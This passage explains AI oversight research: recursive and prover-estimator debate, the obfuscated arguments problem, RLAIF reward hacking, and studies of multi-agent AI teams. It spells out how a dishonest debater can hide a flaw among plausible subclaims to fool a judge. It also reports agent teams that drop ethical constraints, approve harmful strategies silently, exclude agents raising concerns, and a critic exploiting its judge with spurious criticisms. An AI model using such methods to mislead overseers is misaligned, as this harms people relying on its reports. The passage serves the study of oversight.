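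Xu and colleagues report a gain of zero points on deception in their introduction, but their detailed results show that all 17 answers were wrong. Participants had to say whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, so guessing at random would have got about half right. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently and referred none to a person.

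In both cases, the original task included the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, but the model left it out of the subtasks. Correct answers to every subtask would therefore not have helped. Seventeen items are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the transcripts show how it can. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask about the assistant's behaviour whenever the task is to detect deception. That should help if someone recognises that the task involves detecting deception before the model divides it.

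Dividing the items into subtasks also did little to help people correct the AI's mistakes, which is a main purpose of human oversight. On the 76 items that the AI had got wrong, individual participants were right 19.3 per cent of the time on their own and 20.5 per cent with subtasks. The participants were not experts, and the study used one model and one way of dividing the items, so specialists or a better division might give better results.

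In all of these studies, the specification came from researchers, people's judgements or existing sets of questions. Dividing the task helped only with meeting that specification or checking the work.

| Study | Who supplied the specification | Who chose the division | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Researchers, through exact algorithmic problems | Researchers, in code | Models learned to solve five problems without seeing the answers |
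| Ought | Researchers, who chose the claims to judge | Researchers, who wrote the arguments | Participants exposed some false claims |
| Wu and colleagues | Researchers' instructions and people's preferences between summaries | Researchers, by position in the book | About 5% of book summaries reached the average human score |
| Lightman and colleagues | Problems with known answers, and people who marked steps | The model that wrote the solutions | Choice of correct solutions, from 72.4% to 78.2% |
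| Dua and colleagues | An existing set of questions | A model, after examples by people | Scores on questions about a text, by about 5 points |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Existing sets of questions | A model, after examples by researchers | Written reasoning reflected the model's answers better, but accuracy fell |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Researchers, with deliberate gaps | Researchers | Models stopped learning to cheat across several steps |
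| Meyerson and colleagues | The rules of the puzzle and the researchers' strategy | Researchers | 1,048,575 moves without an error |
| Xu and colleagues | Existing sets of questions | GPT-5-mini | Small gains on three datasets, but fewer correct answers overall |

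## Can a false conclusion hide among steps that each look right?

GPT-5-mini left the important question out of its subtasks by mistake. A system that earns reward for convincing a judge could also learn to divide tasks in ways that hide its errors. *Debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), is meant to expose such errors by rewarding a second system for finding them. In this zero-sum game, two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

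In a *recursive* debate, one debater supports its answer with several subclaims, and its opponent picks one to attack. The first debater then supports that subclaim with smaller ones, and this continues until a claim is small enough for a person to judge. The person's verdict on that last claim decides the debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate about a large change to a program. One debater wrote the change, and its opponent alleges that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes the step that calls a library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check which version the company runs without reading the program.

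If every claim splits into ten and the debate goes down six levels, the full argument contains a million small claims, but the person judges only one. Irving and colleagues compare this with a result about computers, in which a judge with limited time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. These are roughly the questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers have a short proof. But perfect play requires unlimited computing power, so the opponent in this comparison always knows which subclaim is false.

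### Debates about physics

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes tests of debate on people that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The team wanted to know how a non-expert could get correct answers from experts. An honest and a dishonest debater argued about physics problems in front of a judge who could not solve them. Judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong (Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*, 2020). Another person, who did not see the debate, answered questions about what the problem meant, so that the debaters would not argue about its wording.

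The researchers changed the rules as they discovered new tricks. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the rules came to require both sides to state their claims and objections explicitly. Some used an ambiguous word and chose its meaning later. To counter this, the opponent could question a teammate of the dishonest debater who had seen the debate only up to that word, and whose answer might contradict the later meaning. Dishonest debaters also made claims that were each true but misleading together, so the new rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer, as well as the claims themselves.

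One trick still worked after all these changes. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a mistake that neither debater could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. As far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

A judge could not identify these dishonest arguments by their length, because honest ones were long too. The researchers expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, and Barnes and Christiano considered this requirement probably unreasonable. Experts may sense from solving many similar problems that an approach is wrong, but this knowledge is tacit, and they may be unable to justify it to a judge.

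### How to build an argument with a hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can defend an answer that may be false. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and should help to establish the answer if assumed true. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to support almost anything.

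They also give a version in formal logic. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater supports F with two claims:

- A
- if A, then F

Exactly one of them is false: "A" if A is false, and "if A, then F" if A is true. Now call whichever claim the opponent attacks X. The dishonest debater picks another unsettled statement, B, and supports X with two more claims:

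- if B, then X
- if "if B, then X" is true, then X

Any claim X can be split into two claims, "X or B" and "X or not B", where B is some other statement. If X is true, both are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Splitting every claim this way doubles the number of claims at each level, but if X is false, each level still contains only one false claim. After ten levels, there is one false claim among 1,024.

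### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a challenge to find its factors, the smaller whole numbers that multiply together to make it. No known method would find them in a practical amount of time, but a computer can quickly show that they exist by using a property of prime numbers. If p is a prime number greater than 2, dividing 2^(p − 1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. For example, dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, although this calculation does not show that 91 is 7 × 13.

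In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest debater runs a test of this general kind on RSA-2048 and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater maintains that the number is prime. Any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater can pick some X below the square root and make two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no factor from 2 to X.
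- RSA-2048 has no factor between X and its square root.

If both were true, RSA-2048 would be prime, so the composition claim holds. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which. A debater who could always tell could factor the number, because each correct choice would halve the range, and about 1,024 choices would leave a single factor. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again.

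The dishonest debater can also complain that one step of the honest proof must be wrong but that it is impossible to tell which. A judge who checks a step of the honest proof will always find it correct, but will almost always find a small range of the dishonest argument correct too.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular argument would fool a judge for long. The honest debater might be able to explain that mistakes in a proof about primality are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. So if nobody finds a mistake, that is good evidence for the honest proof but not for the dishonest argument. They saw no similar way to tell the physics arguments apart.

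### Clear checks and a wrong answer

Random checks rarely find a single flaw in a long argument. If one step in 1,000 is bad, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it and would need to check 500 for an even chance. If ten steps were bad, the judge's chance of finding at least one with 20 checks would rise to 18 per cent, and if 100 were bad, to 88 per cent. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if many of its steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be wrong.

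Checking every step also requires a very accurate judge. A judge that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct steps will reject about ten in an honest argument of 1,000 steps.

People can therefore divide a task into precisely specified parts and still be unable to tell whether the whole is right. In the RSA-2048 argument, a part fails its specification, but almost every check passes and nobody can find the one that would fail.

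Whoever divides a question into parts can also choose where the difficulty goes. A computer can easily tell whether RSA-2048 is prime, but the dishonest debater replaced that question with hard questions about ranges. The same can happen in iterated amplification if the division includes questions the model cannot answer.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives a historical example of how much a few well-placed details can matter. Robert Moses, who never held elected office, drafted New York State laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored and passed these laws did not realise how much power they were giving him.

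The same post describes a remedy that gives up recursion. The first debater writes out the whole argument in steps simple enough for a person to judge, the opponent points to a wrong step, and a person checks that step. Because every step is simple, neither debater can escape scrutiny by relying on a question that is too hard to answer. But the argument may be far too long to write out. Using recursion to shorten it brings the problem back, because if neither debater can evaluate the steps, the opponent has to check all of them to find one wrong answer.

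### Winning without finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but no longer require the opponent to locate the flaw. In *prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, an AI prover, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims, and an AI estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right. She divides that subclaim in turn, and this repeats until a person judges the last one.

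After the final judgement, Alice receives

a(t − p)

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's estimate, and t is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The value of a is 1 if Alice said the estimate was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gets

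0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying that 0.9 is too high also averages zero. Bob can consistently say that the main claim is false, because his estimates describe a situation in which exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. He has avoided losing to Alice even though he has not found the flaw.

The judge isn't consulted in earlier rounds. Alice's reward depends on whether Bob's estimates for the subclaims are consistent with his previous estimate for the claim they support, and on whether she correctly says which way they differ. Bob therefore loses if he calls a claim unlikely and then accepts all the subclaims that would make it true.

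If Alice knew which subclaim was false, she could pick it, say that 0.9 was too high, and gain 0.9. The method therefore assumes that Bob can work out whatever Alice can. Irving suggests using similar models for both roles and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given. He does not expect the guarantee to hold if Alice is a much stronger model.

### Stability, completeness and soundness

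Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the main claim depends on all of them. Bob again gives each a probability of 0.9 and says that exactly one is false, so the main claim is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only 0.1 wrong about each subclaim, so Alice can gain only 0.1 by challenging one.

An honest argument is safer if it doesn't depend on every part being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if, whenever the probability of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the probability of getting the main claim wrong is at most ρε. Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If 40 of 60 studies support it, Bob would have to reject ten of those 40 to remove the majority. If he picks the ten at random, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of being wrongly rejected, so ρ is 4.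 If the claim instead needed all 40 studies to be right, he could defeat it by rejecting one at random. Each would then have only a 1/40 chance of being wrongly rejected, and ρ would be 40.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round so that an honest Alice wins more when Bob's error is exposed than she lost before. A smaller ρ makes training more practical. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, an opponent who picked subclaims at random would find a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. With ρ = 4, training would need about 4³ = 64 debates for a useful signal. If an argument needs all ten subclaims at every level, ρ is 10, so stability gives no advantage over picking at random.

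The main theorem in the original version contained an error caused by the definition of stability. In the July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it. The original definition limited errors in *conditional* probabilities (how likely one subclaim is given the answers to others), while the corrected one limits errors in *marginal* probabilities (how likely each subclaim is by itself). The two kinds of error can differ greatly. Suppose ten subclaims are all true, but Bob thinks exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His probability for each subclaim by itself is only 0.1 too low, but given that the first nine are true, his probability for the tenth is 0 when it should be 1.

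The corrected theorem makes two promises. *Completeness* means that an honest Alice can win. If she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of levels, however much computing power Bob has. *Soundness* means that dishonesty does not pay. For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation and who keeps her average reward to at most

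(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d + 1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. These names almost reverse their meanings for specifications, since completeness here protects correct answers and soundness guards against wrong ones.

Soundness does not require stability. The method may reject a correct argument if it is unstable, but instability does not, on average, help an incorrect argument. The guarantee applies to rewards averaged over many questions, so a single debate can still reach the wrong outcome.

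Two features of the proof limit its practical value. Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each division. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to build one, because its construction uses the correct answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy.

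### Does this rescue recursive methods?

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She did not think the method solved the examples she and Christiano had given. A judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes saw the problem as how to do this without also rejecting honest arguments. She understood the stability condition to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step.

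Irving agreed with her assessment. He and Brown-Cohen had already written that their work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, suggested that the result should still be significant news to most people who knew of the problem, because it shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness. This is a gain for safety, since people would rather lose a good answer than accept a bad one, but it doesn't show how many good answers they would lose.

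Brown-Cohen and Irving's most hopeful answer is that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. Barnes acknowledges that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, and that her recipe may not work for every false claim. In the 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for less exact ones. But someone still has to know that the evidence is independent. If 40 drug studies rely on the same faulty measurements, they can all be wrong, just as repeated votes can share a mistake.

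### Experiments with trained debaters

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google DeepMind both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged the solutions, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers.

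The critic could mislead the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms became much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy rise in a similar experiment while the critic exploited the judge with spurious criticisms.

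These results are encouraging for debate, but they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues had the judge read the whole solution and a criticism of it, so the critic never had to choose which branch of a huge argument to pursue. They mainly measured how often the solutions were correct and how well the judge recognised this, which would not show whether a wrong solution won because its mistake was hard to find. In 2025 Irving said that follow-up experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped for more tests on people and datasets designed to provoke it.

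*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they believe, which helps the honest side only when the model's belief is correct. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters defended opposing statements for three rounds and were not allowed to concede. People and weaker models responded differently, so experiments that use a weaker model as the judge may be a poor guide to how well debate would work with people.

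## What is lost when AI agents divide the work among themselves?

Companies more often use AI agents as a team than in debate, where one AI system argues against another. One agent might plan a job, others do parts of it, and another check the result. Each agent is usually a language model with its own instructions, and all may be copies of the same model. If that model avoids harmful suggestions when it works alone, one might expect a team of its copies to do the same, or to do better because the agents can review each other's work.

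In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic by giving 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running the same model. The teams did ordinary office work, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and most had no instructions to misbehave.

### One model, alone and in a team

Ten of the tasks were client requests to a simulated consultancy. In one, a bank wanted higher profits from lending, and in another, a company wanted to sell more painkillers. Shen and colleagues based each request on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against, so there was always a harmful way to give the client what it wanted. In the team, agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one playing a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list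 of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing its proposal.

The other two tasks went to a simulated software team. A project manager divided the work among coders, who had to approve one another's code. The team had to build a program that recommends news articles and another that decides, within a budget, which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

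Seven language models from different companies gave each consultancy proposal two scores from 1 to 7. The business score used criteria from consulting competitions, such as whether the advice was specific and would quickly raise revenue. The ethics score used eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, including privacy and freedom from discrimination, so it measures how closely a proposal follows a published specification, not ethics in general. For the software, Shen and colleagues ran the finished program and measured, for example, how many views its recommended articles attracted and how many of those articles were misinformation.

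With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better at business and worse on ethics than the single agent. In the consultancy tasks, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher on average. Some of this gap arose because the single agent refused more often and refusals score highly on ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals removed. On a request to expand a social media app, for instance, the single agent averaged 6.53 on ethics and the teams averaged 3.41.

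Automatic graders might give higher scores just for cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters judged what would happen if the client carried out each proposal, without knowing whether a single agent or a team had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agent's proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38. This gap was still large, though smaller than the one between the automatic graders' averages for the same proposals, 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not experts in ethics.

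Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics, so these results do not show how often teams misbehave in everyday use. Their business criteria also lowered the score of any proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. This rule accounts for some of the teams' business advantage, but the ethics gap does not depend on the business criteria.

Opus 4.1 is a 2025 model, and the gap was much smaller with its successor on two of the three kinds of task. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below the single agent's, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

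| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but the gap between its behavior alone and in a team was no smaller than Opus 4.1's. Better training of the individual model can close this gap, but it did not do so every time.

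Shen and colleagues also report large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4, although they describe lower ethics scores only for runs where the prompts told agents to ignore ethics. They found no general gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team. GPT-5-mini worked badly in teams, where it often failed to send emails or formatted them wrongly. Grading the OpenAI models against the Model Spec instead of Anthropic's constitution produced differences in only some scenarios.

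### The limit that nobody applied

One run of the news task, with its code, shows how a team can lose a constraint. Under the written requirements, the program had to pick 50 articles with at least 5 million views in total, and less than 5 per cent of the articles could be misinformation. These two aims conflicted because Shen and colleagues had given misinformation more views on average.

The single agent wrote a program that estimated how engaging each article was and how likely it was to be misinformation. It ranked the articles by

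engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

so that a high risk pushed an article down the list. In the team, one agent wrote documentation stating that the program should minimise the spread of misinformation. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which used

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest scores first. Suppose the program is 0.9 confident about each of these two articles:

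| | Engagement | Misinformation | Single agent's ranking score | Team's ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False story | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Accurate report | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The single agent's program ranks the accurate report above the false story, and the team's program does the reverse. In the actual run, misinformation made up 20 per cent of the single agent's 50 articles and 88 per cent of the team's. The team's list drew 4.1 million views, against 2.7 million for the single agent's. Neither program met the requirements, but only the team's did the opposite of what its documentation described.

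Shen and colleagues attribute the contradiction to how the team divided the task, since neither agent could see the other's work. The team's formula would make sense in a tool that shows fact-checkers the most suspicious articles first, so a coder told only to prioritise misinformation could reasonably have written it. The team's documentation also gave the limit as below 20 per cent instead of 5. The limit applied to the final list of 50 articles, which no single subtask covered, much as the workshop's budget applied to a total that no colleague was responsible for.

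### Why reviewers did not help

Shen and colleagues write that simple forms of review, in which a second agent might notice such a mistake, did not close the gap, though they give no figures. Their transcripts suggest some reasons.

In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without comparing it with their own work. This adds little when the tests don't cover the constraint. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent that had written the ranking code to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

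In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Colleagues with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored these agents and then left them off later emails. When the single agent refused, the task ended, but a team could carry on without the agent that refused.

Other agents tried to be helpful by adding safeguards to a bad plan instead of rejecting it. The bank noted in its request that lower-income households and some minority communities brought in more revenue because they extended their loans and paid late fees. The single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer products. A team of agents proposed focusing on areas with household incomes below $45,000, and responded to the ethical concerns by planning to document the business reasons in case regulators objected.

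The transcripts are good evidence that dividing the work contributed to the gap, but they do not rule out other causes. Agents in a team also get several rounds to improve one another's proposals, which could make a harmful plan more effective. Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancy teams of different sizes and structures and found that the gap did not depend strongly on either. A more direct test would be to copy the ethical constraints into every subtask and see whether the gap closed.

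### What goes wrong in failed runs

Teams of agents also fail at tasks that involve no ethical conflict. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven publicly available systems for running such teams. The systems failed between 41 and 87 per cent of the time on tasks such as programming and mathematics. To find out why, the researchers read the records of what the agents wrote and did, called execution traces.

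Six experts each spent more than 20 hours on 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure, without deciding in advance what kinds to look for. Three annotators then labelled small batches of traces and refined the definitions until they mostly agreed, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then used the definitions to label the full set of 1,642 traces. In a comparison with human labels, o1 found 77 per cent of the failures people marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was wrong.

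| Category | Common examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (5 kinds) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) | 44.2% |
| Coordination (6 kinds) | Drifting away from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) | 32.3% |
| Checking (3 kinds) | Approving wrong output (9.1%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

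The system-design figures come from Cemri and colleagues. The figures for coordination and for the examples of checking come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same categories. It presents these figures as results from its own runs, but its figure for disobeying the task's requirements is identical to Cemri and colleagues'. The total for checking is what remains after subtracting the other categories from 100 per cent. An earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' study called the system-design category "specification issues" and gave it 41.77 per cent, a figure that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still cites.

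The new name fits better because most failures in that category are not gaps in a specification. An agent can repeat a step or disobey a clear requirement even when its specification is good. The coordination category is also broader than it sounds. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 423 traces with a coordination failure and set aside 258 in which one of the two "agents" was only a program that ran code for the other. They confirmed this by hand for just eight. The shares are therefore a rough guide to what goes wrong, and *MAESTRO* (2026) adds that AI judges given the same failed run can disagree about its cause.

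The loss is easier to see in individual traces. In one, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent had information on the required username format but did not pass it on, and the supervisor did not request it, so the logins kept failing. The format should have been part of the interface between their two subtasks.

Changing how agents work together can improve their results even when the model stays the same. In ChatDev, agents play the staff of a software company, and the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 per cent.

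Cemri and colleagues mostly used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their failure rates are probably out of date. Some of the same problems persist in models from 2026. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had its own files and worked for a different person or organisation, with either shared or competing goals. When agents delegated work, they often dropped, narrowed or broadened constraints such as a price ceiling or a requirement to get approval.

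Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In a legal task where the agents shared a goal, the lead agent wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent had the report, but the lead agent had never contacted that agent.

### When a team does better

This does not mean that a single agent is always better. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They gave each arrangement the same tools and total computation, and used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for three of the sets.

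| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Planning in a game | Software faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| Team without communication | about 55 | 17.0 | 44.4 |
| Team with a coordinator | 63.1 | 28.2 | 50.6 |
| Team whose members discuss | 60.9 | 33.2 | 49.4 |
| Team with a coordinator and discussion | 60.4 | 34.6 | 51.1 |

A team of agents with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, but every team did 39 to 70 per cent worse on planning.

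The financial tasks split into parts that agents could work on at the same time. To analyse a merger, one agent read news about regulation, another read company filings and another assessed the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and did not search widely enough.

The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in the right places and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked which materials were available, and a third did the crafting. Looking up the recipe took a moment and every agent could already see the materials, so only the crafting needed its own agent. The agents used much of their limited computation on messages to one another.

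Fixing total computation makes the comparison fair, but it puts teams at a disadvantage that a user could remove by paying for more computation. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The newest models they tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models now exceed that rate on more tasks, so teams may help with fewer of them. But the 45 per cent threshold is a rule of thumb, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in results.

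The gains in financial analysis are compatible with the losses that Shen and colleagues found, because a team can improve on what a score measures while losing a condition that the score omits. Kim and colleagues counted correct answers, and the teams in Shen and colleagues' study also did better on their assigned business goal.

### When every agent is right

A team can also break a rule even when no agent makes a mistake. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen.

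In the first, nobody on the team has a fact that the right action depends on. Suppose teams repeatedly change a shared setting, undo the change and reapply it, and the last event is missing from the log. Three histories then produce the same log, and each requires a different answer. Heng proves that an agent can be sure of acting correctly only if some action is correct in every situation that looks the same to it. If there are k such situations and no action is correct in more than one, no strategy can guarantee a success rate above 1/k. With three situations, the probabilities of giving the three answers add up to at most 1, so the agent gives at least one of them with a probability of 1/3 or less and will usually be wrong when that answer is right.

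Agents cannot recover information that none of them has by discussing the task, because their messages contain only what they already know. In Heng's experiment, a language model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When the event was hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, whether it reasoned for longer, took on reviewer roles or voted. Guessing would solve about 13. When one sentence stating the missing event was added, the model solved all 40 again.

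A study of debates between language models supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the number of agents from three to seven, or giving them explicit roles, did not significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents search for evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent.

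The news team's written requirements, by contrast, included the limit on misinformation. Heng's theorem does not rule out success in such a case, where the team as a whole has the information and only has to pass it on.

In Heng's second kind of failure, the agents have the information but their work does not fit together. Suppose a design agent records a beam's length in metres, a manufacturing agent in millimetres and a cost agent in inches. The manufacturing and cost agents both convert with 25 millimetres to the inch instead of 25.4. Any two agents can convert a length and convert it back without changing it. But a beam of 1 metre becomes 1,000 millimetres, then 40 inches, then 1.016 metres. Only a check that converts a length through all three agents and back to the first can find the error.

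Heng observed a similar problem when agents with separate views merged lists of terms. In 9 of 40 tasks, the merged result treated two terms as the same when they were different under the rules. Comparing the lists two at a time never revealed this, but checking them all together did.

Passing on information was not enough to keep agents within a shared limit. One of Heng's teams had a planner, an agent that ran commands and an agent that verified the result, and the team was allowed 20 commands in total. There was a good reason for each command, but the team went over the limit in all five runs, typically using about three times its allowance. When Heng showed the agents a running count, they still went over in four runs out of five. When the software running the agents kept the count and refused the twenty-first command, none of the five runs went over, and the team made no less progress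 on average.

Five runs is a small sample, and software that refuses a twenty-first command will always keep a team within 20. Most teams exceeded the limit even when shown the count, which is a more informative result. The news team's limit would be harder to enforce with software, which can count commands exactly but would first have to recognise misinformation.

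## Does dividing a task reduce what has to be specified, or move it elsewhere?

Heng's software could hold a team of agents to 20 commands because someone had already chosen that number. Dividing the work between a planner and the other agents did not supply it. A sceptic can build a general argument from cases like this:

1. After a division, someone must still specify every part.
2. Someone must also specify the interfaces between the parts, which the undivided task did not have.
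3. Someone must still state the original requirement, because the composition claim contains it.
4. The hard part of specifying a task is deciding what it should achieve, and dividing the task does not make that decision.

The sceptic concludes that dividing a task moves the work of specifying it, and may add to that work, but never reduces it.

The premise about the original requirement is the most secure, because R stays in the composition claim however someone divides the task. Whether the other premises hold depends on the task, the machine and the people involved. For example, "someone" in the premise about specifying parts doesn't have to be a person, since a language model can write the specifications. But a person then has to check the model's division, as the subtasks about weeds and ground cover showed.

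### Counting the interfaces

Each of n parts could have an interface with any of the other n − 1. Multiplying these numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

Four parts form 6 pairs, and ten parts form 45. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs but only halves the average size of a part.

These are upper limits, because many pairs of parts need no agreement between them. In the charity's workshop, the caterers and the coach company could ignore each other. If each part's output goes only to the next part, four parts have three interfaces and ten have nine. Following Parnas's advice to hide design decisions inside parts also keeps the interfaces few and simple.

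Counting pairs can also underestimate the work, because one interface may need many conditions and some conditions involve more than two parts, as the workshop's budget did.

An undivided task has some of the same dependencies between its parts, but nobody has to write them down. One person planning the whole workshop would have scheduled lunch for when the food arrived, probably without thinking of this as a requirement. Once two people share the planning, one has to tell the other when the food will arrive. Interfaces therefore do add to what has to be specified, but how much they add depends on how well the task is divided.

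### Deciding what to build

The premise that deciding what a program should do is the hard part has a long history in software. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) distinguished the essence of a program, the interlocking ideas it consists of, from the accidental difficulties of expressing those ideas to a computer. Better programming languages had removed many of the accidental difficulties. But Brooks thought the hardest part was "deciding precisely what to build", and a better language does not remove that difficulty.

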